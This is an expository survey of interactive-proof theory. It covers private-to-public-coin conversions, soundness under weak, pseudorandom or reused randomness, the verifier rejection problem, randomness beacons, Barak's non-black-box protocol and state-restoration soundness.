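*6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) and *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum) use two hash tests to extend this to any protocol with one question and one answer. In the simplest case, all possible questions are equally likely and an honest prover always passes.

The prover first states the number N of possible questions, and the parties run a hash test for a set of that size. The prover then answers the question that hits the target. A second test checks that at least 2^ℓ/N coin sequences lead to this question and make the old verifier accept this answer. The prover must exhibit one such sequence, and the new verifier checks it by running the old verifier's program on it. Because the prover must answer before it sees the second hash function, it cannot fit its answer to the coin sequence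 it later exhibits.

Suppose the claim is false and the old protocol had a soundness error of one in a million. Then the old verifier accepts for at most 2^ℓ/1,000,000 coin sequences in total, even if the prover gives the best possible answer to every question. So at most N/1,000 questions can have an answer that works for a thousandth or more of the required 2^ℓ/N sequences. A cheating prover gets one of these questions through the first test with probability at most 1/1,000. With any other question, it passes the second test with probability at most 1/1,000. Its total chance of passing both tests is therefore at most 1/500, whatever N it announced. If each hash function has twice as many outputs as the claimed set has elements, an honest prover passes both tests with probability at least (3/8)², or about 14%.

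In general, some questions are more likely than others, so Goldwasser and Sipser sort the questions into clusters. Within a cluster, the numbers of accepting coin sequences for any two questions differ by at most a factor of about two. The prover states the size of each cluster, and the verifier runs the test on the cluster that accounts for the most accepting sequences. With ℓ coins there are about ℓ clusters, so this cluster accounts for at least about 1/ℓ of all accepting sequences. For protocols with several rounds, the parties repeat the procedure. Each round ends with a claim about how many accepting sequences fit the transcript so far, and the next round tests that claim. The last round leaves a complete transcript with a single coin sequence, which the verifier can check directly.

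### Choosing a cluster by its weight

Since the verifier tests only the heaviest cluster, a cheating prover can exaggerate all the others. If every accepting coin sequence lies in one cluster, the prover can claim that each of the others is almost as heavy, which inflates the total about ℓ-fold without being checked. It can do this again in every round. The original conversion therefore needs the number of accepting sequences for a true claim to exceed the number for a false one by a factor on the order of ℓ^r, which is around ten billion for 100 coins and five rounds. The verifier can create such a gap by running many copies of the old protocol in parallel before converting it.

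Goldreich and Leshkowitz propose an alternative to the original conversion, which always draws questions from the same cluster. In their version, the verifier picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to the weight that the prover claims for it. When both parties are honest, each question then comes up about as often as it did in the old protocol.

The verifier is now more likely to pick a cluster whose size the prover exaggerates, and the prover then has to defend the exaggeration. If the prover claims twice as many questions in a cluster, the verifier is about twice as likely to choose it. But the hash test is then half as likely to produce a question that helps a cheating prover, meaning one with enough accepting sequences to narrow the gap between the prover's claim and the truth. These two effects cancel in the analysis, which lets Goldreich and Leshkowitz show that each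 round loses only a constant factor, regardless of the number of coins. They also show that this scheme cannot avoid losing some constant factor. The converted proof has r + 1 rounds.

The improvement is mainly theoretical, because the constant in the proof is 2^144 per round when clusters span a factor of two. The original loss, on the order of ℓ, is much smaller for any realistic number of coins, though the new method's true loss could be far below the proven bound.

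*A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018) gives a conversion from private to public coins for protocols with a constant number of rounds. It runs the original verifier's program only once and worsens completeness and soundness by only an arbitrarily small constant. Unlike the Goldwasser–Sipser conversion, the one in *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2017) keeps the number of coins the same up to a constant factor, but it may change the number of rounds.

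Theorists accept these drawbacks because public-coin proofs are much easier to manipulate. To show that any interactive proof can be given perfect completeness, or can use half as many rounds, they first convert it to public coins and then modify the result. According to Goldreich and Leshkowitz, nobody knows how to prove either fact directly for private-coin protocols. Replacing the verifier with a hash function also requires public coins, because anyone can recompute the hash and so its output can't be kept secret.

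Katz and Bun both use the public-coin protocol for graph non-isomorphism to show that graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete, meaning not among the hardest problems in NP. If it were, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Honest provers that must be efficient

The Goldwasser–Sipser theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, and the conversion relies on that power. In the private-coin graph protocol, the honest prover only has to decide whether H matches G₀ or G₁. Bun notes that Babai's 2016 algorithm solves this problem in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. In the public-coin version, the prover has to find an element of W that hashes to a random target. The obvious method is to try the elements one by one, but for graphs with 20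 vertices, W has 5 quintillion elements.

Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that any general conversion has this drawback if it treats the old prover and verifier as black boxes, which it can run but not inspect to see how they work. The result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, since modern encryption depends on them.

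The obstacle matters for doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover must run in polynomial time and the verifier much faster, ideally in little more time than it takes to read the input. A client that pays a server for a computation needs such a proof. Arnon and Rothblum show that Vadhan's barrier applies to these proofs too. A polynomial-time verifier could trivially avoid the barrier by solving the problem itself, but then it would have no reason to use a prover.

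They also prove a rough converse. If a certain type of one-way function did not exist, every doubly efficient private-coin proof with a low enough soundness error would have a doubly efficient public-coin version. In a hash test, the prover's hard task is to find coins that lead to a question with a given hash value, which amounts to inverting an easily computed function. Without such one-way functions, the prover could do this quickly.

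The barrier does not apply to some private-coin protocols, because the prover can count the coin sequences that fit a partial transcript. For these protocols, Arnon and Rothblum build the transcript one bit at a time. Suppose that 1,024 sequences are still possible, of which 600 continue the transcript with a 0 and 424 with a 1. The prover states both numbers. The verifier checks that they add up to 1,024, then picks 0 with probability 600/1,024 and 1 otherwise. At the end, one coin sequence should remain, and the verifier checks the whole transcript against it.

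If the prover can count exactly, this conversion does not increase the soundness error, but it needs many more rounds because each bit of each message takes one. A protocol with three rounds and messages of 1,000 bits would need 6,000 rounds. Arnon and Rothblum apply the method to a proof that a large network is close to bipartite, meaning that its vertices nearly split into two groups with edges only between them. The verifier in this proof tosses so few coins that the prover can list every possible sequence of tosses.

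### Verifiers with constant memory

Private coins do increase what can be proved to a verifier with very little memory. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins*, by Gezer and Say, shows this for a verifier that can move back and forth over its input but can remember only a fixed amount, however long the input is. A constant number of private coins is enough for such a verifier to check that a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. No such verifier can do this with public coins alone, however many coins it tosses and however long it runs.

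The method goes back to Say and Yakaryılmaz (2014). A palindrome can be checked with two fingers that start at opposite ends of the string and move one letter at a time, since the letters under them should always be equal. The verifier can follow only one finger, so it secretly tosses a coin to choose which. At every step, the prover reports the letters under both fingers, and the verifier checks that they match and that the letter reported for its own finger is correct.

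If the string is not a palindrome, the two letters differ at some step. The prover must report equal letters there, so it lies about at least one finger, and the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/2. After 20 passes with 20 coins, the error is below one in a million for a string of any length. If the prover could see the coins, it would lie about the finger the verifier isn't following.

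A polynomial-time verifier would gain nothing from 20 coins, since the prover could list every possible conversation. A constant-memory verifier cannot use such a list because it cannot check that the conversations are consistent with each other. It cannot run the hash test either, because the hash function's description grows with the input and would not fit in its memory.

Say and Yakaryılmaz showed that a constant number of public coins lets constant-memory verifiers check only what they could have decided without a prover. Gezer and Say then showed that with a constant number of private coins and polynomially many public ones, such a verifier can check exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. However, a dishonest prover has a small chance of keeping the verifier running forever.

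As Gezer and Say (2020) recount, Condon and Lipton proved in the late 1980s that constant-memory verifiers can check membership in any set whose members a computer program can recognise, as long as the verifiers need not reliably halt on false claims. Dwork and Stockmeyer showed that even when these verifiers must halt with high probability, they can verify more with a prover than they could decide alone. Private and public coins become equally powerful once the verifier has enough memory and time.

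### How long the coins must stay secret

In the private-coin graph protocol, the verifier must keep c and π secret only until it has the prover's answer. It can then publish them safely, provided that it draws new coins for the next run. In a longer private-coin protocol, the verifier may toss all its coins at the start and reveal only part of the result with each question, so it must hide the rest until the prover has sent its last answer. A public-coin verifier has no secret to keep between rounds, because it can toss each coin only when it needs it.

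Anything that can be proved interactively to a polynomial-time verifier can therefore be proved with fresh coins that need not stay secret, but the verifier has to switch to the converted protocol. If it keeps the original protocol and its coins leak before the prover answers, soundness is no longer guaranteed. A verifier that reuses the same hidden coins for many claims may also leak them through its pattern of acceptances and rejections.

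## Weak, pseudorandom and reused randomness

The soundness proofs so far assume that every coin is fair, independent, and unknown to the prover until the verifier sends it. Real verifiers get their coins from noisy circuits, from programs that stretch a short random string, or from secret values they drew long ago. A prover may be able to partly predict these coins, and how much this helps depends on how many bits of uncertainty remain.

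### How much a partial prediction helps

Suppose the challenge has ℓ bits and the prover has already fixed a false message that survives a fraction ε of the 2^ℓ possible challenges. Suppose also that the challenge has min-entropy k given everything the prover knows, meaning that no value has probability above 2^(-k). Two lines then bound the error:

1. At most ε·2^ℓ challenges let the false message pass, and each comes up with probability at most 2^(-k).
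2. The probability that one of them comes up is therefore at most ε·2^ℓ·2^(-k) = ε·2^(ℓ−k).

Each missing bit of min-entropy can double the soundness error. With ℓ = 100 and ε = 2^(-40), the false message survives 2^60 of the 2^100 challenges. If a faulty source leaves 80 bits of min-entropy, the bound rises from 2^(-40) to 2^(-20). The cheater can reach this bound if the source picks uniformly among 2^80 values that include all 2^60 favorable ones. With 40 missing bits, the bound is 1 and no longer guarantees soundness.

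The same calculation applies to all the coins of a longer protocol, including private ones, because any fixed prover strategy succeeds on at most a fraction ε of the coin sequences. In the taste test, suppose Arthur's coin lands heads 60% of the time. If Marla always guesses heads, she passes 50 rounds with probability 0.6^50, or about one in 120 billion. That is still small, but far larger than the roughly one in 10^15 for a fair coin. Language models asked to choose at random are also biased, often more strongly.

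Min-entropy is the right measure here because a source can be unpredictable on average and still be easy to guess. A source that outputs 100 zeros half the time and 100 fair bits otherwise has about 51 bits of Shannon entropy, which measures average unpredictability, but only about 1 bit of min-entropy. A prover that prepares for the zeros passes half the time.

### Stretching a seed

Most programs draw a short random seed, often 128 or 256 bits, and stretch it with a pseudorandom generator. The generator is deterministic, so the same seed always gives the same output, and the prover may know its code. A cryptographic generator is secure if no feasible computation can distinguish its output from truly random bits.

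The min-entropy bound is not useful for a verifier that generates its coins from a short seed. If it stretches a 128-bit seed into 10,000 coins, those coins have at most 128 bits of min-entropy, at least 9,872 fewer than true coins. The protection comes from the prover's limited computing power. Suppose a cheating prover passed with probability 2^(-40) against true coins but 1/100 against generated ones. Running the prover and verifier together on a string of bits, and noting whether the verifier accepts, would then help distinguish generated coins from true ones. If both programs are fast, so is this test, and the generator is not secure. With a secure generator, the error against bounded provers is therefore at most ε, the error with true coins, plus the small advantage of the best feasible test. Because this guarantee covers only bounded provers, an interactive proof run with such a generator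 is only an interactive argument.

A prover with unlimited computing power can defeat any pseudorandom generator once it has seen enough output. In a public-coin protocol, two 128-bit challenges reveal 256 bits of output. The prover runs the generator on all 2^128 possible 128-bit seeds and keeps those that match. Each wrong seed matches with probability about 2^(-256), so almost certainly only the true seed remains, and the prover can compute every later challenge.

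If the generator is weak, the prover can predict challenges with school algebra. Suppose a verifier running sumcheck modulo 97 computes each challenge by multiplying the last one by a secret a and adding a secret b. Its first three challenges are 10, 53 and 74. The differences are 43 and 21, so a is 21/43, which is 5 modulo 97, and b is 53 − 50 = 3. The next challenge will be 5·74 + 3 = 373, or 82 modulo 97. The prover can now send a false line that meets the true one at 82. Python's standard random module uses the Mersenne Twister, a generator with a much larger state. Even so, anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can compute its full state.

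### A generator with too few seeds

A strong generator also fails if its seed is easy to guess. In 2006, a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed code that fed unpredictable data into the generator in Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, because the code triggered warnings in a debugging tool. After that, the only input that varied was the process ID, which had at most 32,768 values. Until Debian announced the fault in May 2008, affected machines generated keys that an attacker could list in advance, about 32,768 for each key type, key size and kind of processor.

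This failure harmed the provers, not a verifier. People log in to remote machines by proving that they know a secret key, and an attacker could find that key in the list. Debian also warned users about DSA signature keys generated safely elsewhere but used on an affected machine. A DSA signer, like the prover in Schnorr's protocol, draws a new secret k for each signature. In the earlier example, the prover answered 5 to the challenge 5, so someone who knows that k was 3 can compute the secret as (5 − 3)/5, which is 7 modulo 11.

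A verifier that drew its challenges from the same library would have been no safer. A cheater in Schnorr's protocol can prepare for only one challenge, so with 128-bit challenges ε is 2^(-128). With 15 bits of min-entropy, the bound becomes 2^(-15), or one in 32,768. Repeating the protocol within one process would hardly help, because every challenge comes from the same seed, and the prover could identify the seed from the first challenge and predict the rest.

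### Sources that are never quite random

Bits from a physical source may be biased and correlated in ways nobody can describe exactly. *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis, Ong and colleagues, 2004) studies what a verifier can do when its source is guaranteed only to have some min-entropy. The source produces blocks of n bits, and each block has min-entropy at least k even given all the other blocks. If the blocks are single bits, this is a Santha–Vazirani source, in which each bit may be biased up to a fixed limit and the bias may depend on the other bits.

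No fixed function can turn every such source into even one fair bit. Whatever function the verifier chooses, a source could slightly favor the strings that the function maps to 0 and still have enough min-entropy. A randomness extractor avoids this problem by using a short random seed as a second input. For most seeds, its output is nearly uniform. But a verifier with only a weak source has no good way to draw the seed, so in the construction of Dodis and colleagues it uses all of them:

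1. The parties start from a public-coin protocol in which a cheater passes with probability at most 1/12 and an honest prover with probability at least 11/12.
2. In each round, the verifier sends a raw block from its source. Applying the extractor to this block with every possible seed gives one challenge per seed.
3. The prover answers each challenge as part of a separate conversation.
4. At the end, the verifier accepts if more than half of the conversations are accepting.

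The seeds are short enough that the number of possible seeds grows only polynomially with the length of the claim. Even so, 20-bit seeds would require about a million simultaneous conversations.

For a random seed, the extractor's imperfections add at most 1/12 to the error over all rounds, so if the claim is false, the average share of accepting conversations is at most 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The share exceeds 1/2 with probability at most 1/3, because otherwise the average would be higher than 1/6. The prover sees each block in full as soon as it arrives, but the next block still has min-entropy given all the earlier ones.

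The construction works even if each block has only a small fraction of a bit of min-entropy, as long as that fraction shrinks no faster than polynomially. It also does not change the number of rounds. A verifier with such a source can therefore check every claim it could check with perfectly random coins.

The same sources can't support commitments, encryption or zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems. Dodis and colleagues prove that these are impossible if the party that needs to hide something has only a slightly imperfect source. For example, a sender might commit to a bit using a random string r. If the commitments to 0 and 1 differ for many values of r, some slightly biased source lets the receiver see the difference. If they are the same for almost every r, the sender can open its commitment either way, so the commitment isn't binding. Soundness survives because the verifier only needs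 to be hard to predict, while a commitment must make two different messages look alike. Dodis and Yao note in *Privacy with Imperfect Randomness* that differential privacy, a guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any one person, was later found to be an exception.

### Secret coins used more than once

Perfectly random coins also stop protecting the verifier if it reuses them and the prover learns its verdicts. Suppose a verifier knows the correct value at one secret position in a list of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries and checks every list it receives at that position. The prover sends a list with errors throughout the first half. If the verifier rejects, the secret position is in that half, and if it accepts, the position is in the other half. The prover then corrupts half of the remaining candidates and sends the list again. Each verdict removes one bit of min-entropy, so after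 20 verdicts only one candidate is left. From then on, the prover can falsify the other 1,048,575 entries and pass every time.

Freivalds' check has the same weakness if the verifier reuses one vector r of zeros and ones. The prover can add an error to one entry in column j of a correct product, and the check passes exactly when r_j is 0. If the matrices have 1,000 columns, the prover can learn the whole vector from 1,000 verdicts.

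The prover needs rejections to find the secret position. If the verifier stopped for good after its first rejection, the prover would have to avoid the secret position in every list it sent, and its chance of doing so would be no better than if it had put all those errors into a single list. Its chance of narrowing the candidates to one without a rejection would therefore be only 1/1,048,576.

This attack is a practical concern when a weak computer delegates computation to a stronger one. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) gives a protocol in which a client has workers compute one function F on many inputs and prove that the results are correct. The client does a lot of computation at the start to generate a secret key, then uses the key to check each result quickly. But *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai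 and Vadhan, 2010) points out that the protocol is sound only as long as a cheating worker never learns that the client has rejected a proof, a limitation cryptographers call the verifier rejection problem.

Chung and colleagues build their own protocol from a spot check. The client picks a random test input r and computes F(r) in advance. It later sends r and the real input x in random order, and rejects if the worker's answer for r is wrong. If x is also random, the worker cannot tell r from x, so it cheats successfully with probability at most 1/2.

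A real input x may not look random, so the client encrypts it with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the worker compute on data without decrypting it. As a test, the client uses an encryption of zeros prepared earlier, which the worker cannot feasibly distinguish from an encryption of x. If the client sends ten separately encrypted copies of x and ten tests, the worker must falsify the results for all ten copies and none of the tests to cheat undetected. A blind guess has a 1 in 184,756 chance of succeeding. But if the worker learns which ciphertexts are tests, it can answer those correctly and falsify the rest. Chung and colleagues add another layer of encryption to the exchange so that the client can reuse its tests, but a rejection can still leak information about them. Repeatedly grading AI systems on the same hidden tests creates a similar problem.

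### Remedies for the verifier rejection problem

The client could keep its verdicts secret, but refusing to pay for bad work or sending the same job to someone else can reveal them. It could also repeat the setup after each rejection, but in the protocol of Gennaro and colleagues this takes at least as much work as computing F once. Chung and colleagues greatly reduce the client's work by having a worker do most of the setup and prove that it did so correctly. They also describe a pipelined version that prepares replacement setups in advance, so the client doesn't have to wait after an occasional fault. *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) gives a two-message protocol with no separate setup to reuse. The protocol stays sound even if the worker learns all earlier verdicts, though the security proof needs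 a new and rather strong cryptographic assumption.

Public verification removes the problem because anyone can check a proof, so the prover can compute the verdict itself and learns nothing from the verifier's answer.

A verifier that needs to keep its randomness secret can use a check whose verdict the prover can nearly always predict, so that the verdict reveals little about the secret. *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments via Linear Interactive Proofs* (Bitansky, Chiesa and colleagues, 2022) studies algebraic proofs in which every prover strategy makes the verifier accept either with certainty or almost never. Freivalds' check has this all-or-nothing property if the secret vector's entries are random numbers modulo a large prime p. A correct matrix product always passes, and any given false one passes with probability at most 1/p. If p = 2^31 − 1 and a prover submits 1,000 false products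 against the same secret vector, the chance that any of them passes is below one in two million. But if the verifier checks a list by reading one secret position, a list with errors in half its entries passes half the time, so the verdict can give the prover a full bit of information about that position. The paper shows that traditional proofs in which the verifier reads a few positions of a long string cannot have the all-or-nothing property.

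*Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (Quach, Rothblum and Wichs, 2019) builds zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP that remain sound when the prover sees many verdicts. The main component, due to Cramer and Shoup, tests whether two numbers are the public bases g and h raised to the same exponent. The verifier picks secret numbers a and b and publishes only g^a·h^b. In a group with a prime number p of elements, p pairs (a, b) fit this value. If the exponents differ, any given proof is correct for only one of those pairs. A rejection therefore rules out only one of p candidates, whereas the hidden-position check lost half its candidates each time. This part of the argument holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

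*Adaptively Sound Zero-Knowledge SNARKs for UP* (Mathialagan, Peters and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) defines reusable soundness as soundness against an efficient prover that can submit proofs to the verifier and see the results. It describes an approach in which the only valid proof of a claim is a pseudorandom string that the verifier computes from the claim and a secret key. A public but scrambled program releases this string to anyone who has a witness. A false claim has no witness, so a cheater must guess the string, and each rejection rules out only the string that was tried. The paper's own protocol achieves reusable soundness similarly, for claims that have at most one witness.

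### Coins that both sides can trust

In an interactive proof, normally only the verifier needs to trust the coins. But a prover with a secret may worry that a dishonest verifier will choose its challenges to extract information, and a third party who reads the transcript later may trust neither the prover nor the verifier.

In 1981, Manuel Blum described a way for two parties to toss coins jointly. In a version that generates challenges, the prover first fixes its message. The verifier then commits to a random string, say 0110, the prover replies with its own string, say 1100, and the verifier opens the commitment. The challenge has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, so here it is 1010. If either party draws its string uniformly and independently of the other's, the challenge is uniform.

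The commitment must hide the verifier's string until the prover has replied and prevent the verifier from changing it afterward. The party that commits learns the challenge first and can refuse to open the commitment. If the prover were the one committing, it could back out of every unfavorable challenge, so the verifier would have to count a refusal as a failure. If both parties collude, they can produce any challenge, so a third party will be convinced only if it trusts at least one of them.

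Tossing coins jointly does not fix weak randomness, because the party that commits needs better bits than a merely unpredictable source provides, as Dodis and colleagues proved. Two independent sources with enough min-entropy can be combined into nearly uniform bits, but Dodis and colleagues question whether one party's sources are really independent.

A randomness beacon publishes new random values at regular intervals, an idea that Michael Rabin proposed in 1983. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes 512 bits every minute. It signs each value and links it to earlier ones with a hash, so later changes are detectable. Users must still trust that the institute doesn't choose the values to favor someone or reveal them early.

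The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organizations, runs a beacon called drand that spreads this trust among its members. A minimum number of members must each contribute part of a digital signature, from which anyone can compute the next value. The values are unpredictable as long as fewer than that number collude and nobody can forge the signature. The members' secret keys determine all future values, so a prover with unlimited computing power could compute those values in advance, as it could with a pseudorandom generator.

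A beacon works only for public-coin protocols, because the prover sees each value at the same time as everyone else. The prover must commit to its message before the value appears. A protocol with 20 rounds needs 20 successive values, which takes about 20 minutes at one value per minute.

Some systems use the hash of the latest block in a cryptocurrency's ledger as a beacon. This assumes that whoever produces the block will not give up its reward to avoid an inconvenient hash. A cheating prover that could afford to discard 15 blocks could choose among 16 hashes, which reduces the min-entropy of the verifier's randomness by up to four bits and multiplies the soundness error by at most 16.

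## Provers that hold the verifier's program or can restart it

A prover may have access to the verifier itself as well as to the challenges it sends. If the verifier runs on a server, the prover might have a copy of its source code, a copy of its memory that includes the random numbers it is about to use, or a way to restart the machine.

In Schnorr's protocol with a 20-bit challenge, a cheating prover that has only the verifier's source code passes with probability one in 1,048,576. If it also knows the verifier's random numbers in advance, it always passes. If it can instead restart the verifier 1,000 times, and the verifier draws a new challenge each time, its chance of passing is about one in 1,000.

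### Holding only the program

The definition of soundness already allows the prover to have the program, so publishing the code cannot raise the soundness error.

A prover with the verifier's code can run its own copy as often as it likes, using coins it tosses itself. In the 20-bit example, it would pass about one in a million of these runs. The prover can learn from them how challenges are distributed, but not which challenge the real verifier will send next, because the real verifier tosses its own coins.

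If the verifier's code contains a mistake that a prover can exploit, the soundness error is high even if no one has read the code, because the error is a maximum over all prover strategies, including the one that exploits the mistake. Keeping the code secret only makes that strategy harder to find.

### Barak's protocol

Boaz Barak's 2001 zero-knowledge protocol depends on the difference between having the verifier's program and having both the program and its coins. Zero knowledge requires a simulator that produces convincing transcripts without the prover's secret. In *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier*, the full version of the 2001 paper, Barak (2008) notes that a simulator has two advantages over a real prover. It has the verifier's coins, so it can determine the next question, and it can retry after a failure and keep only the successful attempt.

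He compares retrying to editing a video. Someone who makes one basketball shot in ten has a one in ten billion chance of making ten in a row live, but needs only about 100 shots to edit together a video that shows ten in a row.

Earlier simulators treated the verifier as a black box that they could run, rewind and retry, but not inspect. Knowing the verifier's coins doesn't help such a simulator, because a dishonest verifier can have its randomness written into its program, for instance as a complicated function that computes each challenge from the messages received. Goldreich and Krawczyk had proved that black-box simulation fails for every public-coin protocol with a constant number of rounds and a very small soundness error, except for claims that an efficient verifier could check without a prover.

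Barak's simulator gets around this by using the verifier's program as a substitute for the missing secret. In a basic version of the protocol, n is a number such as 128 that sets the level of security, and x is the claim:

1. The prover sends z, a commitment to a string of 3n zeros.
2. The verifier sends r, a string of n random bits.
3. The prover shows that at least one of two statements is true. Either x is true, or the string committed to in z is a program that prints r when it receives z as input.

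Step 3 is a short interactive argument designed to hide from the verifier which of the two statements the prover relied on. An honest prover knows a witness for x and uses it, so the zeros in step 1 are only a placeholder.

If the claim x is false, a cheating prover needs the statement about the program to be true. The commitment fixes the program before r arrives, and a deterministic program prints at most one string when given z. So at most one of the 2^n possible values of r makes the statement true, and the verifier draws that value with probability at most 2^(-n).

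Committing to the honest verifier's program does not help the cheater either. That program tosses n coins and sends the results, so it prints r only if it runs on the coins the verifier will toss, and the cheater does not have those.

The simulator receives the program of a verifier, possibly a dishonest one, and supplies the verifier's coins itself. To keep the description short, it draws a small random seed and stretches it into as many coins as the verifier needs. It then writes these coins into the program and commits to the result. When it sends this commitment as z, the verifier runs on the same coins and replies with the string that the committed program prints. The statement about the program is therefore true, so the simulator can prove it in step 3 without knowing anything about x.

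The committed program computes r from z just as the verifier does, even if a dishonest verifier's method is convoluted. The verifier can't tell that it is interacting with a simulator, because the commitment hides its contents and step 3 hides which statement was used.

The simulator commits to the verifier's code, runs it and proves a fact about the run. It never has to rewind the verifier or understand the code, and Barak argues that it does not really reverse-engineer the program.

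### How many fresh bits the verifier needs

The simulator and the cheating prover differ only in what they know about r when they commit. If the cheating prover knew all but 20 bits of r then, it could write the known bits into its program, guess the rest, and succeed with probability 2^(-20). If it knows none of the n bits, the probability is 2^(-n).

Barak also gives a version that stays zero-knowledge when a verifier runs many sessions at once. The verifier may then compute r from messages in other sessions that the simulator sent after making its commitment. The committed program therefore takes an extra input, in which the simulator lists those messages. The prover may choose this input after seeing r, but the input can be at most half as long as r.

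A cheater can use the extra input too, so a fixed program can now print many different strings. If r has 1,000 bits and the extra input has 500, the program can print at most 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings, and a random r is among them with probability at most 2^(-500). More generally, if the extra input has h bits and r has min-entropy k given everything the prover knew when it committed, the program can print r with probability at most 2^(h−k).

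Suppose the cheater knows 400 of the 1,000 bits in advance. The remaining 600 bits of min-entropy still keep its chance of success below 2^(-100). But if the cheater knows 600 bits, it can put those in the program, supply the other 400 through the extra input, and succeed every time. The verifier therefore needs more fresh bits than the extra input can carry.

In this version, r has n^4 bits to leave enough room for the simulator. For n = 100, r has 100 million bits, so the extra input can have up to 50 million. If each of 100 sessions contains five prover messages of at most 10,000 bits, the simulator must list at most 5 million bits.

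Another variant drops the commitment. The verifier sends a string r of 6n random bits, and the prover must prove either x or that some program less than half as long as r prints r within a time limit. There are fewer than 2^(3n) programs that short, so a random r has such a description with probability below 2^(-3n). The simulator has one, because the verifier's program and a short seed together take less than 3n bits. If an honest verifier stretched r from a short seed, r could also have a short description, but a secure generator should prevent the prover from finding it.

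To handle verifiers whose programs are too long to fit in the commitment, the verifier first picks a hash function, and the prover commits to the hash of a program. If a cheating prover could often succeed in this version, one could run it with a random string r after it had sent its commitment, then rewind it to that point and run it again with another random string. To succeed both times, it would need two different programs with the same hash, one that prints the first string and one that prints the second. Cheating is therefore infeasible if finding two such programs is infeasible.

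The complete protocol is an interactive argument, because step 3 is sound only against provers with bounded computing power.

### Restarting the whole run

A prover that doesn't know the verifier's coins can still benefit from extra attempts. Suppose the verifier draws new coins for every run, and a cheater passes one run with probability at most ε. The probability that it passes at least one of T runs is at most Tε, even if it adapts to earlier runs. For independent attempts, this bound is close to the exact probability when Tε is small. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε = 2^(-20), at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds with probability about 61%.

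The verifier can offset extra attempts of this kind with little extra work. To allow for up to a million restarts, it can make the challenge 20 bits longer or add 20 repetitions of a test with error 1/2. This removes the prover's advantage, provided that the prover can only start again from the beginning.

### Rewinding one round at a time

A prover that can return the verifier to the middle of a run is much harder to stop than one that can only restart the whole run. Suppose Schnorr's protocol is repeated 128 times in succession, with each challenge restricted to 0 or 1. A cheater can prepare for only one of the two challenges in each round, so it passes a normal run with probability 2^(-128). If it can only restart the whole run, it needs about 2^128 attempts.

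Now suppose the cheating prover can rewind the verifier to the start of the current round. It guesses the challenge and prepares its first message to fit the guess. If the guess is wrong, it discards the attempt, rewinds the verifier, and tries again with a new message and a new challenge. Each round takes two tries on average, so the whole protocol takes about 256. With 300 tries, the prover succeeds more than 99% of the time.

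Doubling the number of rounds only doubles this work. The number of bits in each challenge matters far more. The following table shows different ways to divide 128 challenge bits among rounds, for a protocol where a cheater must guess each full challenge. An ordinary run has soundness error 2^(-128) in every row.

| Successive challenges | Bits in each | Average number of tries with rewinding |
|---|---|---|
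| 1 | 128 | 2^128 |
| 2 | 64 | 2^65 |
| 4 | 32 | about 17 billion |
| 8 | 16 | 524,288 |
| 16 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 1 | 256 |

Private coins can make rewinding even more damaging. In the taste test, Marla could name the cups and, if she was wrong, return Arthur to the moment before her answer and give the other one. The cups would still be in the same places, so she would never need more than two tries per round. Flipping new coins for later rounds doesn't help Arthur, because he flipped the current round's coin before the point Marla returns him to.

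### State-restoration soundness

*Interactive Oracle Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, 2016) drew attention to state-restoration attacks, in which the prover can return the verifier to any earlier point and continue from there with new coins. In a public-coin protocol, an earlier point is a partial transcript, because the verifier has no secrets. The state-restoration soundness error for T tries is the maximum probability that a prover that receives at most T challenges in total obtains a complete accepting transcript for a false claim.

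The error therefore depends on T. For Schnorr's protocol with one 128-bit challenge, it is about T·2^(-128), as long as finding the secret exponent remains infeasible. For the version with 128 one-bit challenges, it is above 99% at T = 300, even though the two protocols have the same ordinary soundness error.

A protocol with many rounds can still be sound against a prover that rewinds the verifier. In sumcheck, a cheating prover needs only one lucky challenge, and each challenge is lucky with probability at most d/q, where d is the degree of the polynomial and q is the number of values the verifier can draw. A prover that receives T challenges in total, however often it rewinds, therefore succeeds with probability at most T·d/q. With d = 2 and q close to 2^61, a billion challenges give it at most about a one in a billion chance of success.

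To cheat in the 128-round protocol, a prover must get lucky in every round. In an ordinary run, its chances of success in each round multiply, so it is very unlikely to pass them all. A prover that can rewind the verifier can retry each round until it succeeds before moving on to the next.

Cryptographers use a related property, round-by-round soundness, to tell the two situations apart. It requires a rule that marks each partial transcript of a false claim as doomed or not doomed. The empty transcript is doomed, and the verifier rejects every complete transcript that is still doomed. If a transcript is doomed, then whatever the prover sends next, the verifier's next challenge must leave it doomed except with a small probability. In sumcheck, a transcript is doomed as long as the remaining claim is false, and each challenge makes that claim true with probability at most d/q. No such rule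 works for the protocol with 128 one-bit challenges, because a successful cheating run has to stop being doomed at some round, and the cheater gets past that round with probability 1/2.

If a single challenge ends the doomed state with probability at most ε, then T challenges end it with probability at most Tε, no matter how the prover rewinds. Holmgren (2019), in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks*, shows that round-by-round soundness and state-restoration soundness are equivalent. Verified zkEVM's *Oracle Reductions*, part of a project to check proof systems formally, treats plain soundness and state-restoration soundness as separate properties.

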